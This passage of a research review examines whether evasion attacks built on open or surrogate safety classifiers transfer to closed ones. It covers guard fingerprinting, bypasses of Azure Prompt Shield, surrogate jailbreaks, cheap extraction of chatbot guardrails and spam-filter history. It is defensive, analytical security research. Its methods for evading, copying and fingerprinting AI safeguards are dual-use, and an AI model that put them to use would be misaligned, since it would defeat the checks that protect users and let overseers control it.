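Attackers may also change their methods. If they use simple methods because those work, they have a reason to switch once classifiers block those methods, and coding assistants have made switching easier. Gao's study, which has a single author and no outside funding, suggests that someone with a free chip and a published classifier could already try more complex methods.

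## Whether attacks built on an open classifier work on a closed one

An attacker who can't inspect a closed classifier can practise on a surrogate, a model they can run privately. They alter harmful texts until the surrogate no longer flags them, then submit the altered texts to the closed service. The surrogate might be a published guard model, a general-purpose language model, or a model trained on the closed system's own answers. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports using this last method on ChatGPT and two other chatbots.

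Practising on a surrogate helps only if the surrogate and the target make some of the same mistakes. Suppose surrogate A and target B each miss 10% of harmful texts. If their mistakes are unrelated, a text that gets past A will get past B 10% of the time, no better than a harmful text chosen at random. If B misses half of the texts that A misses, the rate is 50%, and practising on A has made the attacker five times as successful. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the target misses unaltered harmful texts.

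Different developers' classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because developers often train on the same public collections of labelled prompts and write policies with similar categories of harm. Many also start from the same few open language models. NVIDIA's Aegis, for example, is Meta's Llama Guard with further training. If a kind of text is rare in all the public collections, most classifiers trained on them will probably classify it poorly.

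### Finding out which guard a system runs

If a company runs a published guard unchanged, an attacker who knows which guard it is can build attacks directly on the published copy. Yang and colleagues built a tool, AP-Test, to identify the guard. It uses a candidate guard's weights to write harmless questions, with extra text attached, that the candidate wrongly flags but other guards should pass. If a chatbot refuses those questions, it is probably running the candidate.

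AP-Test turns the refusals into a match score. Write r for the share of test questions that the chatbot refuses and c for the share that the candidate guard flags when tested alone. Then

match score = (min(r, c) / c)²

and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. In practice, the chatbot has to refuse more than about 71% as often as the guard would.

The researchers tested four candidates: WildGuard and three generations of Llama Guard. For each of two language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, they built 11 systems, one with no guard and ten with different guards checking the input. AP-Test correctly determined whether the candidate was present in all 88 cases. Always answering "no" would have been right about 86% of the time, but AP-Test also detected the candidate every time it was present. It did equally well when the guard checked the chatbot's answers instead, and in 36 systems that combined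 different input and output guards.

AP-Test checks for widely downloaded guards and can't identify a fully proprietary one. The researchers didn't test whether knowing the guard made it easier to evade. They note that a developer could also use AP-Test to check whether somebody is running its guard without permission.

AP-Test also provides some of the best evidence on private variants of published guards, although Yang and colleagues didn't present it that way. Questions written to trigger the original Llama Guard also triggered both versions of Aegis, with match scores of 1.00 for the stricter one and 0.81 for the more permissive one. The match score is the square of the relative refusal rate, so the more permissive Aegis refused about 90% as often as Llama Guard, even though NVIDIA had trained it further on different data. Questions written for Llama Guard 2 scored only 0.22 on Llama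 Guard 3, which refused them about 47% as often as Llama Guard 2 did.

These questions caused false alarms, but an attacker trying to evade a guard wants it to let harmful content through. Further training might remove one kind of mistake and leave the other. Still, a company that fine-tunes a published guard shouldn't assume that its private copy has lost the original's weaknesses.

The low scores on unrelated guards are weaker evidence about whether attacks transfer, because AP-Test is designed to avoid text that other guards would flag. When the researchers switched that part off, questions written for Llama Guard 3 made a system with WildGuard refuse 86% of the time. The text may have exploited a weakness that the two guards share, or it may simply have looked more harmful.

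### An open detector against Azure Prompt Shield

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (April 2025), by William Hackett and colleagues at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University, is the most direct test of a published classifier as a surrogate for a closed one. The test used Protect AI v2, an open prompt-injection detector that returns a verdict and a confidence score, as a surrogate for Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which returns only a verdict.

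The researchers used eight existing methods that estimate which words matter most to a classifier's verdict and then change those words. They ran each method twice, once ranking the words with Azure's verdicts alone and once with Protect AI v2's scores. In both cases they sent the altered prompts to Azure. They report the improvements as relative changes, the largest of which is 33%, but that 33% is an increase from 9 prompts to 12. The counts below come from converting their percentages:

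| Prompts that got past Azure Prompt Shield | Jailbreaks (of 78) | Prompt injections (of 476) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of eight methods, without the open detector | 10.1 | 303.8 |
| Mean of eight methods, with the open detector | 11.4 | 333.0 |
| Best method without the open detector | 12 | 333 |
| Best method with the open detector | 15 | 348 |

The open detector added 1.6 percentage points on average for jailbreaks and 6.1 for prompt injections. The largest gain on jailbreaks was 3 prompts, for example from 12 to 15, which could easily be chance. The largest gain on injections, from 292 to 341 prompts, is too big to dismiss as chance. But an attacker would use whichever method worked best, and the best method on injections improved only from 333 to 348, or about 3 points. One of the eight methods did slightly worse with the open detector on both sets.

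Most of the successful jailbreaks may have needed no attack, because Azure missed 8 of the 78 prompts before anyone altered them. The best method without the open detector therefore added about 4, and the best method with it added about 7. Azure also caught only 59% of unaltered injections, although that percentage seems to come from a larger set of 650 prompts. The study gives no query counts, but ranking words on a private copy of the open detector probably saves queries to Azure, which might matter more to an attacker than 3 extra points.

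Hackett and colleagues also tried twelve simple changes to the text that require no weights, scores or practice. On average, these changes got 72% of the injections and 60% of the jailbreaks past Azure. They got 70% and 73% past Meta's Prompt Guard, whose weights are public. Three other open detectors did about as badly or worse on most of the tests. But the detector that resisted the changes best, Protect AI v2, was also open, and it missed only 20% of the injections.

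The most effective of the twelve changes got every prompt past every detector, so an attacker in April 2025 had little reason to use a surrogate for Azure's detector. The researchers checked that altered prompts still worked on a chatbot, but say this needs more rigorous measurement. They reported the techniques to the companies before publishing, and Microsoft may have improved its detector since.

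The study tested only one closed product, Azure, and one surrogate, Protect AI v2, and the two detectors may have little in common. A surrogate closer to Azure's own model might have given better rankings, but nobody outside Microsoft knows which model that would be.

### A general-purpose model as the surrogate

McKenzie and colleagues tested transfer against a much stronger defence they built, which protected Alibaba's Qwen3-14B chatbot with an input classifier and an output classifier. Both classifiers were Google's general-purpose Gemma 2 model, prompted with detailed instructions and worked examples. The harmful test items came from ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests with no plausible innocent purpose.

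The baseline was an existing attack that rephrases each request up to 40 times and does not take classifiers into account. It succeeded on 99% of the requests when the chatbot had no classifiers and on 0% when it had the Gemma 2 pair. When published guards replaced the Gemma 2 pair, the same attack succeeded 84% of the time against Llama Guard 4, 77% against Llama Guard 3 and 64% against WildGuard, so an attacker would not need a surrogate to beat those three. It succeeded 13% of the time against ShieldGemma.

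The researchers then attacked the Gemma 2 defence in two ways. In one, the attacker had no access to the weights but could see which part of the system had blocked each request, so they could work on one part at a time. This raised the success rate from 0% to 71% in the best of four attempts, and took 507 hours on an H100 chip. The result was slightly harder to repeat on chatbots from Google and Meta, where the lowest success rate was still above 30%.

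In the other, the attacker couldn't tell which part had blocked a request, so they developed attacks on a surrogate system. The surrogate's classifiers were Qwen3 with a very short instruction, and the attacker used their scores but not their gradients. These attacks succeeded 33% of the time on the real target, after only 15 hours of computing, which cost about $30.

The surrogate in this experiment was a general-purpose model that anyone could download, with an instruction that anyone could write, rather than a safety classifier, so withholding the weights of every guard model would not have prevented the attack. The surrogate and the target came from different companies, and the target had much more detailed instructions, so the surrogate evidently doesn't have to closely resemble the target for an attack to transfer.

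The 33% may be too high for an attacker with the access the researchers assumed. They developed ten candidate attacks and picked the best by testing them on the target's classifiers separately, which such an attacker couldn't do. They say they did this to save time, and that an attacker could test candidates on the whole system instead. That would take more queries, giving a service that watches its logs more chances to notice. On the other hand, the attack cost only $30, and someone who spent as much on the surrogate as the researchers spent on the direct attack might do better.

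To get past the output classifier, an attacker has to make the chatbot add misleading text to its answer. These attacks transferred only when the misleading text came after the harmful content. A classifier that scores an answer as the chatbot writes it, as Anthropic's does, would score the harmful content first and could cut the answer off. McKenzie and colleagues say their transfer attack would be ineffective against such a system.

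Their advice to keep close siblings of a live classifier private isn't based on their own transfer experiment, which involved no siblings. They cite Yang and colleagues for it, and the Aegis results offer some support. They could have tested the advice by using ShieldGemma as the surrogate, since Google made it from the same Gemma 2 model that served as the target. If ShieldGemma had produced a success rate well above 33%, the difference would have shown how much more a published relative helps an attacker than a freely available stand-in does.

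McKenzie and colleagues also attacked two commercial systems by querying them directly, without a surrogate. A single approach drew harmful answers from Claude Opus 4 on 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and on all 100 when a language model could reword the questions. They got past GPT-5's safeguards too. Both companies confirmed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

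The Claude attack suggests that a surrogate might help most at the start of an attack. The researchers' automated search failed on its own because the input classifier blocked every attempt, which left the search with nothing to improve on. It succeeded only after they had found a partly working approach by hand. They also say that the volume of harmful queries would have got their account banned if Anthropic hadn't approved the work. A surrogate that shares even a few of the target's mistakes could let an attacker find a partly working approach in private, then improve it with a search on the live system. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a commercial classifier.

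### Toxicity classifiers and Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga used much weaker surrogates. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxic text, once on Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and once on machine-written statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset. They attacked the resulting four classifiers by changing individual words, then gave the altered texts to Meta's Llama Guard 2, which is about 70 times the size of BERT.

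| Surrogate | Collection | Transfer to Llama Guard 2, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |
| BERT | Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends on the dataset, not the type of model. Llama Guard 2's policy covers hatred of minority groups, which is what ToxiGen contains, but not the general rudeness that makes up much of Jigsaw. So the surrogate and the target had learned to detect the same thing with ToxiGen but not with Jigsaw. The type of model seems to have mattered too, since in their results attacks built on BERT transferred about 1.7 times as often as attacks built on RoBERTa with both datasets.

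The low overall rates at which attacks overturned correct verdicts on Jigsaw shouldn't reassure anyone, because they partly reflect how few correct verdicts on toxic comments there were to overturn. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that the researchers set out to alter were toxic, and Llama Guard 2 recognised about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments before any attack. The rates for toxic comments therefore probably rest on a few dozen texts at most.

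Some of the transfer on ToxiGen may also be noise. When attacks built on BERT changed the wording, Llama Guard 2's accuracy fell by 7.9 points, from 68.5% to 60.6%, even though 14.6% of its verdicts counted as transferred mistakes. The changes must therefore have corrected some wrong verdicts too. A classifier that is right about two-thirds of the time probably has many texts close to its threshold, and almost any rewording will push some of them across in both directions. The study doesn't report testing Llama Guard 2 on randomly reworded texts, which would have shown how many mistakes resulted from using BERT.

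### Image moderation

The most successful transfer attacks of 2026 are on images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to unsafe images and asked two commercial chatbots whether the images were unsafe. The share recognised as unsafe fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are averages over four categories: violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking content.

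The researchers sent nothing to the commercial models while preparing the images. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a published type of model that matches pictures with captions. As in the experiment with Gemma 2, the surrogates were general-purpose models, so the attack used no guard's weights. The targets, GPT-5.5 and Claude, were also general-purpose models that had been asked to act as moderators. A company's dedicated image classifier might do better or worse.

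The same paper shows how much transfer depends on the attacker's method. In a separate test, the goal was to make a model describe an altered picture as a different picture the attacker chose. Against ten leading commercial models, an earlier attack succeeded 36.2% of the time on average, while the new one, using the same three surrogates, succeeded 77.1% of the time. A low transfer rate in a study from 2024 or 2025 may therefore be due more to the attacks available then than to any lasting difference between the models.

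Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help them resist the attack. In the same kind of test, the attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a lot of it. If a model misreads a picture at first, longer reasoning may only reinforce the mistake.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that image guards would flag them, which could make a service reject its own customers' requests. With full access to the weights of four guards, they succeeded 78% to 84% of the time, without knowing in advance what a user would ask about the picture. They worked out the changes using the guard's own vision encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, so these rates apply to services that run the same guard.

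Without access to their targets' weights, Nie and colleagues optimised against three surrogate models at once. They penalised changes that worked on only some of the surrogates, so that the remaining changes would be likely to work on a fourth model. An attacker who wanted to cause false alarms on a closed guard could try the same method.

Attacks on text classifiers probably don't transfer as easily as attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly without a person noticing, but in a text has to replace whole words or characters and keep the request understandable. The rates against GPT-5.5 and Claude are therefore a reason for concern about image moderation, but only weak evidence about text classifiers.

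### What predicts transfer

Whether a jailbreak transfers seems to depend a lot on how similar the two models are internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open chat models, which gave 380 ordered pairs of source and target. It measured similarity by checking, over 10,000 ordinary prompts, whether two models represented the same prompts as close to each other. The more similar the models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer, so a strong jailbreak can work on a model that has little in common with its source.

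These were chat models, and a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe" may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, a guard that a company makes by training Llama Guard further should be among the easier targets for someone practising on Llama Guard, because a little extra training usually leaves most of a model unchanged. The Aegis results fit this. A classifier built from a model nobody else has would be harder to imitate, but some attacks developed on Qwen3 also worked on Gemma 2, so a different starting model isn't enough by itself to stop them.

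Whether an attack transfers also depends on its form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change its internal representations. The researchers optimised a string of 80 artificial "words", which exist only as numbers inside the model, and moved it between language models whose internals have the same dimensions. It mostly failed to make the other models produce more harmful text. Attacks made of ordinary text can transfer. A person typing into a closed service can send only text, so they could not use the artificial words even if those did transfer. A high success rate from manipulating an open model's internals is therefore almost no evidence about the risk to closed models.

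An attack can seem to transfer to a second defence when that defence is just weak. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attacked several defences of one chatbot separately, then tried each set of 100 attack prompts on all the others. The prompts developed against a guard model got past that guard only 3% of the time, but they got past five of the other six defences 76% to 78% of the time and the sixth 55% of the time. They succeeded 78% of the time against the chatbot with no defence. The attack can hardly have transferred, since it had failed on its own target. The five defences were stopping almost nothing, so any prompts that worked on the undefended chatbot would have passed them.

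In that study, the defence the prompts faced accounted for 97.7% of the variation in success rates, and the defence the attacker had practised on accounted for 0.7%. This was a single run, with each defence set to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. So the strength of the target probably deserves more attention than which defence the attacker practises on, at least when most of the defences are weak.

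The decision to publish a guard depends most on how much it would help attackers as a surrogate. Measuring this would mean attacking one strong closed classifier with a published guard as the surrogate, with a general-purpose model as the surrogate, and with no surrogate, on the same budget each time. No study appears to have done all three. Hackett and colleagues compared attacks using a published detector with attacks using no surrogate, but simple tricks already beat their target. McKenzie and colleagues used a general-purpose surrogate against a strong defence, but didn't try a published guard.

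The evidence has a similar gap for private variants of published guards. Researchers have tested transfer between versions of Google's file classifier, but for text guards the only evidence is AP-Test's false alarms. A developer could fill this gap with little work by training a published guard further on its own data, building evasion attacks on the original, and counting how many still work on the variant.

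## Whether a closed classifier can be kept secret

A developer who keeps a classifier's weights private still has to let people use it, and every verdict gives an outsider some information. If an attacker can collect enough verdicts to train a good copy, an attack known as extraction, withholding the weights only delays them for as long as the copying takes. *Train Proxy via Replication*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques from the American nonprofit MITRE, describes the usual steps. The attacker queries the private model many times, trains a separate model on its answers, and then practises evasion on the copy. Pearce (2021), in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial ML*, slides for a security conference, says an attacker needs only some starting data and a way to submit inputs and observe outputs.

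If a company runs a published guard unchanged, attackers don't need to extract it. They can identify it with a tool like AP-Test and download it.

### Copying ChatGPT for under $85

The November 2025 study *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* reports copying the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a match above 0.92, for less than $85 in fees. The researchers started from Llama 3.1, a public chat model with 8 billion parameters. In each round, Llama answered a batch of prompts and the target chatbot graded the answers from 0 to 6, partly on how closely they resembled what it would have said. The researchers then trained Llama to earn higher grades, and wrote new prompts based on those where Llama and the target disagreed most. Copying ChatGPT's handling of prompt injections took 600 rounds, or at least 4,800 queries if each round used one batch of eight.

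The 0.92 comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions, so it doesn't measure how often the copy and the original give the same verdict on a harmful prompt. Most chatbots probably answer such questions alike, and the researchers don't report Llama's score before training. If it already scored 0.88, the training added very little. Copies trained on jailbreaks had F1 scores from 0.93 for DeepSeek to 0.95 for ChatGPT.

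A more useful comparison is how harmful the answers of the copies and the originals were. The researchers had Llama Guard score them (lower is safer):

| Chatbot | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, copy | Injections, original | Injections, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

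On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. On injections, the copies were closer to the originals, and slightly safer than them when GPT-4o did the scoring. A copy that is much more lenient than its target is not very useful for practising attacks, because many attacks that get past it will fail on the target.

The researchers also probably didn't copy a guard at all. They saw only each chatbot's final output, so they couldn't tell a filter's decisions from the main model's own refusals. They trained on the chatbot's assessments of answers, which a separate filter could have affected only by blocking or changing the exchange. They produced a small chatbot that behaves somewhat like a large one.

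The paper never uses the copies for evasion. Its section on "attack transferability" tests whether a copy trained on jailbreaks can also recognise prompt injections, and the reverse. The copies did learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The copy of ChatGPT caught 85% of jailbreaks, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. But these figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels, not with ChatGPT's decisions.

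An attacker may not need a faithful copy. McKenzie and colleagues' attacks transferred 33% of the time from a surrogate that was not trained on the target's answers. Spending the $85 on a copy would be worthwhile only if practising on it worked better than practising on a free model, and the study doesn't test this.

### The refusal classifier inside a language model

A chatbot's refusals also depend on a kind of classifier. Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases, so the model has in effect decided whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) looked for this decision inside five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers kept only the first part of the stack, attached a very simple classifier, and trained it to predict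 whether the whole model would refuse.

With as little as a fifth of the layers, the copies reached F1 scores above 80% for all five models. These scores measure copying more directly than the values test, because they count agreement with the full model's decisions, including its mistakes. The copies did worse on prompts from a collection they hadn't trained on. For Gemma 1, an F1 score of 90% took about a fifth of the layers on familiar prompts and half on unfamiliar ones.

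Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also used their copies for attacks. A gradient attack on the full Llama 2 model got past its refusals 22% of the time. When they attacked a copy made from half of the model and sent the results to the full model, the rate was 70%. They think this is because the usual attack tries to force one particular opening sentence, while an attack on the copy only has to change its classification. They counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so the 70% may include answers that are useless to an attacker.

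The method needs the main model's weights, so it doesn't show that anyone can copy a closed model's classifier. An outsider can't copy Anthropic's probe this way without Claude's weights, for example. But a company running an open main model has already exposed that model's refusals, even if its guard is private.

### Proofpoint's spam scores

The clearest case of researchers copying a closed classifier and then evading it involves an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. The filter scored incoming messages and wrote the scores into their headers, the technical information that travels with an email. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, a 30 March 2020 entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could collect these scores, build a "copy-cat" model from them and use it to write emails that got better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities,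 says the researchers did this against the live system and that their malicious emails went undetected, but it gives no success rate.

Outsiders could see the scores in bounce messages. If a company's mail system accepted an email for a nonexistent address and then returned it, the returned header could still contain the score.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the copy was of limited use:

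- Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes, while the attack assumes that it doesn't.
- The vast majority of customers also use a second scoring engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient, so the researchers' method of copying from a batch of scores doesn't work on it.
- The score that the researchers modelled was an interim one that the product doesn't use directly to block spam.
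- The copied engine detects only spam. Other parts of the product look for viruses and malware.
- Customers can stop the bounce messages by checking that recipients exist, which Proofpoint already recommended, and can remove the score header without making the filter less effective.

Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low", and MITRE's entry gives the same figure. The rating accounts only for a small leak of information, not for the spam that might get through as a result.

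The second engine is Proofpoint's best argument, because a copy made from one person's mail may not predict how the filter treats someone else's. The five-minute updates are harder to assess, because Proofpoint says it updates the *rules* that often but doesn't say how often it retrains the model that the researchers copied. If the model changes little for months, the copy stays about as useful over that time.

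### A detector that shipped inside the product

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known child sexual abuse images as people uploaded photos to iCloud. Part of the system, a neural network called NeuralHash, ran on the user's device and turned each picture into a 96-bit fingerprint that Apple could compare with fingerprints of known illegal images. NeuralHash recognises particular pictures and doesn't judge new ones, so it isn't strictly a safety classifier, but an attacker trying to evade it would use a private copy in the same way.

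A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash hidden in an earlier release of the iPhone's software and published a working version. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* reported that within hours someone had used it to make two unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. Apple (2021) had already said that NeuralHash would ship in the operating system so that security researchers could check what it did.

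Apple did keep a second fingerprinting method secret on its own servers. If an account had at least 30 matches, this method would check the matching pictures again before a person looked at them. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a security blog, explains that the second method had to be secret because an attacker could otherwise make a picture that fooled both. Apple could protect the method more easily on a server, and replace it without changing the software on anyone's phone. This comes close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the server's method as the replaceable secret.

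The second method protected innocent people from false matches but did not stop evasion, because a picture that NeuralHash fails to match never reaches the server's check. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* identifies only one defence against evasion, keeping NeuralHash secret, and that would have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system. The post also points out that anyone who wanted to avoid detection could turn off iCloud photo uploads.

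In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) measured how much the extracted network helped. Using gradients, they changed the fingerprints of all 10,000 test photographs in about five steps on average, with edits that people could hardly see. They counted changing a single bit as success, which would have been enough to avoid a match if the system needed exact matches, as Educated Guesswork says it did. The attack still worked every time when they required it to change more than half of the bits.

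They also tried edits that any photo program offers, which require neither the network nor technical knowledge. On 1.28 million photographs, some of these edits changed more than a third of the bits on average. Having the network therefore helped an attacker make the changes less visible more than it helped them evade detection. It also let the attacker check that an edit had worked, which is difficult when the phone never reveals whether a picture matched.

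Apple later withdrew the plan, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. They extracted it again from an iPhone, and the private copy was useful to them even though they treated it as a black box. They searched for unaltered photographs of different faces with the same fingerprint and found several after about 65,000 calculations, whereas an ideal 96-bit fingerprint should need about 280 trillion.

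### What makes secrecy last

Hiding scores makes copying a classifier slower, because a score with three decimal places can carry about ten bits of information, while a verdict carries one. Proofpoint's customers could remove the score header without weakening the filter, so there was little reason to show it to senders. But hiding scores isn't enough to prevent evasion. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI searched for bypasses using only verdicts, without building a copy of a classifier.

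Limits on queries probably work less well against copying than against a direct search for a bypass. Pearce lists the fact that extraction needs no adversarial examples as one of its advantages. Someone copying a classifier can send mostly ordinary text, which won't trigger a rule that closes accounts after 20 flagged messages. The copier must send some harmful text to learn where the classifier draws the line, and more of it for a narrow subject such as biological weapons, where ordinary text reveals almost nothing. The guardrail study proposes that providers monitor for patterns of probing and withhold or blur their answers to suspicious users, but it doesn't test these measures.

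They also suggest changing the guardrail over time. At $85 a copy, an attacker who had to start again every week would spend $4,420 a year, which a criminal group could afford. The greater benefit of frequent changes is that the attacker would have to keep querying the guardrail and risk detection each time. Changing the guardrail helps only if the new version makes different mistakes. Proofpoint's approach of scoring separately for each recipient is better in this respect because it limits where a copy is useful as well as for how long.

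None of these measures helps once the classifier runs on the user's own device. Struppek and colleagues conclude that an attacker will then always have access to the model and can calculate its gradients.

Software on servers can leak too, especially when many organisations run it. Microsoft has never published the algorithm behind PhotoDNA, an older fingerprinting tool that more than 150 organisations use to find abuse images, but leaks have let researchers, including Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, run it on their own computers. They confirm that their results hold for the version in use today, so the leaks haven't made Microsoft replace it with something that behaves differently. Replacing it would be a large job, because the organisations that hold the databases would have to calculate new fingerprints for the known images and every user would have to switch. A company that runs a private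 classifier only on its own servers could replace it without involving other organisations, provided it finds out about the leak.

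## Spam filtering with public rules

SpamAssassin is a long-running open-source program that mail servers use to score incoming email. Its developers have never tried to hide its rules, which are in plain text in every copy, and they also list its tests and default scores on a public web page. Attackers could therefore study the filter without having to extract its rules or wait for a leak.

Each rule checks for one sign of spam, such as a phrase or a malformed header, and carries a score. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) explains that the program adds up the scores of the rules that match and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.0. If a message matches rules worth 2.4, 1.7 and 1.2, its total is 5.3, and a spammer who reads the list can see that avoiding any one of the three would get the message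 through. The list helps a spammer in the same way that a gradient helps someone attacking a neural network, but because the filter only adds up scores, the list shows the exact effect of each change rather than an approximation.

Besides its published rules, SpamAssassin checks online blacklists of machines known to send spam, and it can use a statistical filter that learns from a site's own mail. A spammer can't read either of these from the rules.

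### The developers' argument about secrecy

In 2005 SpamAssassin's developers were arguing about whether publishing rules ruined them. *Rules Project* records a pattern that contributor Loren Wilton called "moderately strange". He reported that a rule posted on the users' mailing list lost about 80% of its effectiveness, usually within about 16 hours, and was virtually useless within a week. Yet the rules in the program itself, which anyone could read or download, suffered no such loss. People could even discuss on the list how a rule worked without harming it, as long as nobody posted its text.

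Wilton gave no data, so it's hard to know how much of the 80% came from spammers reading the list. People tend to write a rule when a particular mailing is flooding in, and many mailings would have ended within days anyway. The rules in the program had also survived months of testing, which would have weeded out those aimed at short-lived mailings. But the end of a mailing doesn't explain why posting a rule did more harm than discussing it. Posting may have done harm because it identifies one rule as effective, while the installed program contains hundreds of rules. Wilton guessed that most people who write spam software would find the developers' code repository too much trouble to use.

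Justin Mason, another developer, agreed that publication was a problem but thought the project could do nothing about it, because its parent organisation, the Apache Software Foundation, required open development. Mason also doubted that secrecy helped much. If a secret would improve filtering for only a few months at a few sites, Mason preferred to publish it, partly because spammers might change their methods anyway and partly because openness drew new people into the work. Mason made an exception for evidence needed to convict a spammer. To keep up when spammers changed their methods, Mason recommended "fast, fast turnaround on rule publishing". Despite favouring openness, Mason mentioned other techniques without describing them, adding "let's not talk about them here".

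### Who reads the rules

SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* adds to the case for openness, treating the demand for secret rules as a case of the security-by-obscurity fallacy that Kerckhoffs's principle warns against. It concedes that some spammers keep track of the rules, especially the more technical phishing gangs, but says many don't. A rule named "JODY" matched the words "My Wife, Jody" from a chain letter dating back to the 1990s. The rule was in SpamAssassin for many years and still caught mail, because people who forward chain letters copy them word for word.

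Other spammers couldn't react even if they wanted to, because most of them bought their mailing software and many rules detected characteristics of that software. A spammer caught by such a rule had to wait for the supplier to change the program and then upgrade, which could take several months. Users of pirated copies often couldn't upgrade at all.

The developers also describe spammers adapting to a secret filter. In 2002 and 2003, the developers noticed extra text in spam that seemed designed to defeat systems that recognise a message by its fingerprint and share the fingerprint with other users. Several such systems were open source, so the developers assumed that spammers were responding to those. They later saw the documentation for a piece of spam software, which said its makers had added the extra text to get past a similar but secret system at AOL, then a very large email provider.

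The documentation is good evidence of the spammers' motive, but how they worked out what AOL was doing is less certain. The developers suggest only that it was trial and error, possibly with test accounts. This is at least plausible, since researchers later copied Proofpoint's closed filter from its scores. AOL had far more customers than the sites running open-source filters, and spammers seem to have focused on the larger audience. If so, a secret filter protecting millions of people may attract more effort from spammers than a public one protecting thousands.

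### How long a public rule lasts

Mason tested this question on a single rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005). The rule, MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS, recognised the format of a marker that some mailing software used to separate the parts of an email. It matched about 17.5% of the project's spam collection and no legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it on 15 May 2004, it reached the public code repository the next day, and ordinary users received it in version 3.0.0 in mid-September.

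Mason graphed the rule's matches on mail received from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about as effective during its four months in the repository, declined a little more after the release, and was still catching what Mason called "a good portion of spam" a year after it became public. Mason gave no figure for the decline. The rule isn't typical, because Mason chose it to show that very successful rules can last, but it does show that a public rule can last far longer than Wilton's 16 hours.

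Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010, with the blacklist checks switched off. The rules introduced in each release matched less spam after that release came out, except for those in the newest release, which had not been out long. The researchers infer that spammers noticed which tactics the filter detected and used them less.

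The study's data could look the same even if no spammer read the rules. Developers write rules against the spam they have already received, so the rules will suit that spam best. Each release after the earliest did best on spam from the year before it appeared. Spammers may also drop a tactic because their mail stops arriving, which would happen with a secret filter too. Without a secret filter for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of publishing a rule from the effect of enforcing it.

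Use of individual tactics changed in different ways after SpamAssassin began to detect them. A malformed message identifier fell from 23% of spam to 1%, while a tactic involving subject lines rose from 1% to 5%. In 2010, about a fifth of spam belonged to a group that even the 2002 release had mostly caught, so many spammers had ignored eight years of public rules. In *SPAM CONSTRUCTION TRENDS* (2008), Irwin and Friedman also found that some tactics died out while others survived, based on 169,274 messages collected over five years.

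The developers kept replacing rules. Version 3.0.0 dropped 315 of the 591 rules in version 2.6.4 and added 187. An undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, found that the filter's effectiveness hadn't changed substantially over two years, as both it and the spam evolved. The result is modest, but it is what Mason's argument predicts for a public filter with active maintainers.

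### Spammers who ran the filter themselves

Reading a public filter's rules is slow, and spammers found it easier to run the filter on their own messages. Desrosiers (2004), in *SA rules adjustment*, a message to a software developers' list, said that spammers were already installing SpamAssassin and altering each message until it scored low enough to pass. Desrosiers gave no evidence, but Smith (2005) soon provided some, reporting in *Slightly OT*, an exchange on a mailing list for mail administrators, that a commercial spam program called Send-Safe came with SpamAssassin built in for testing messages.

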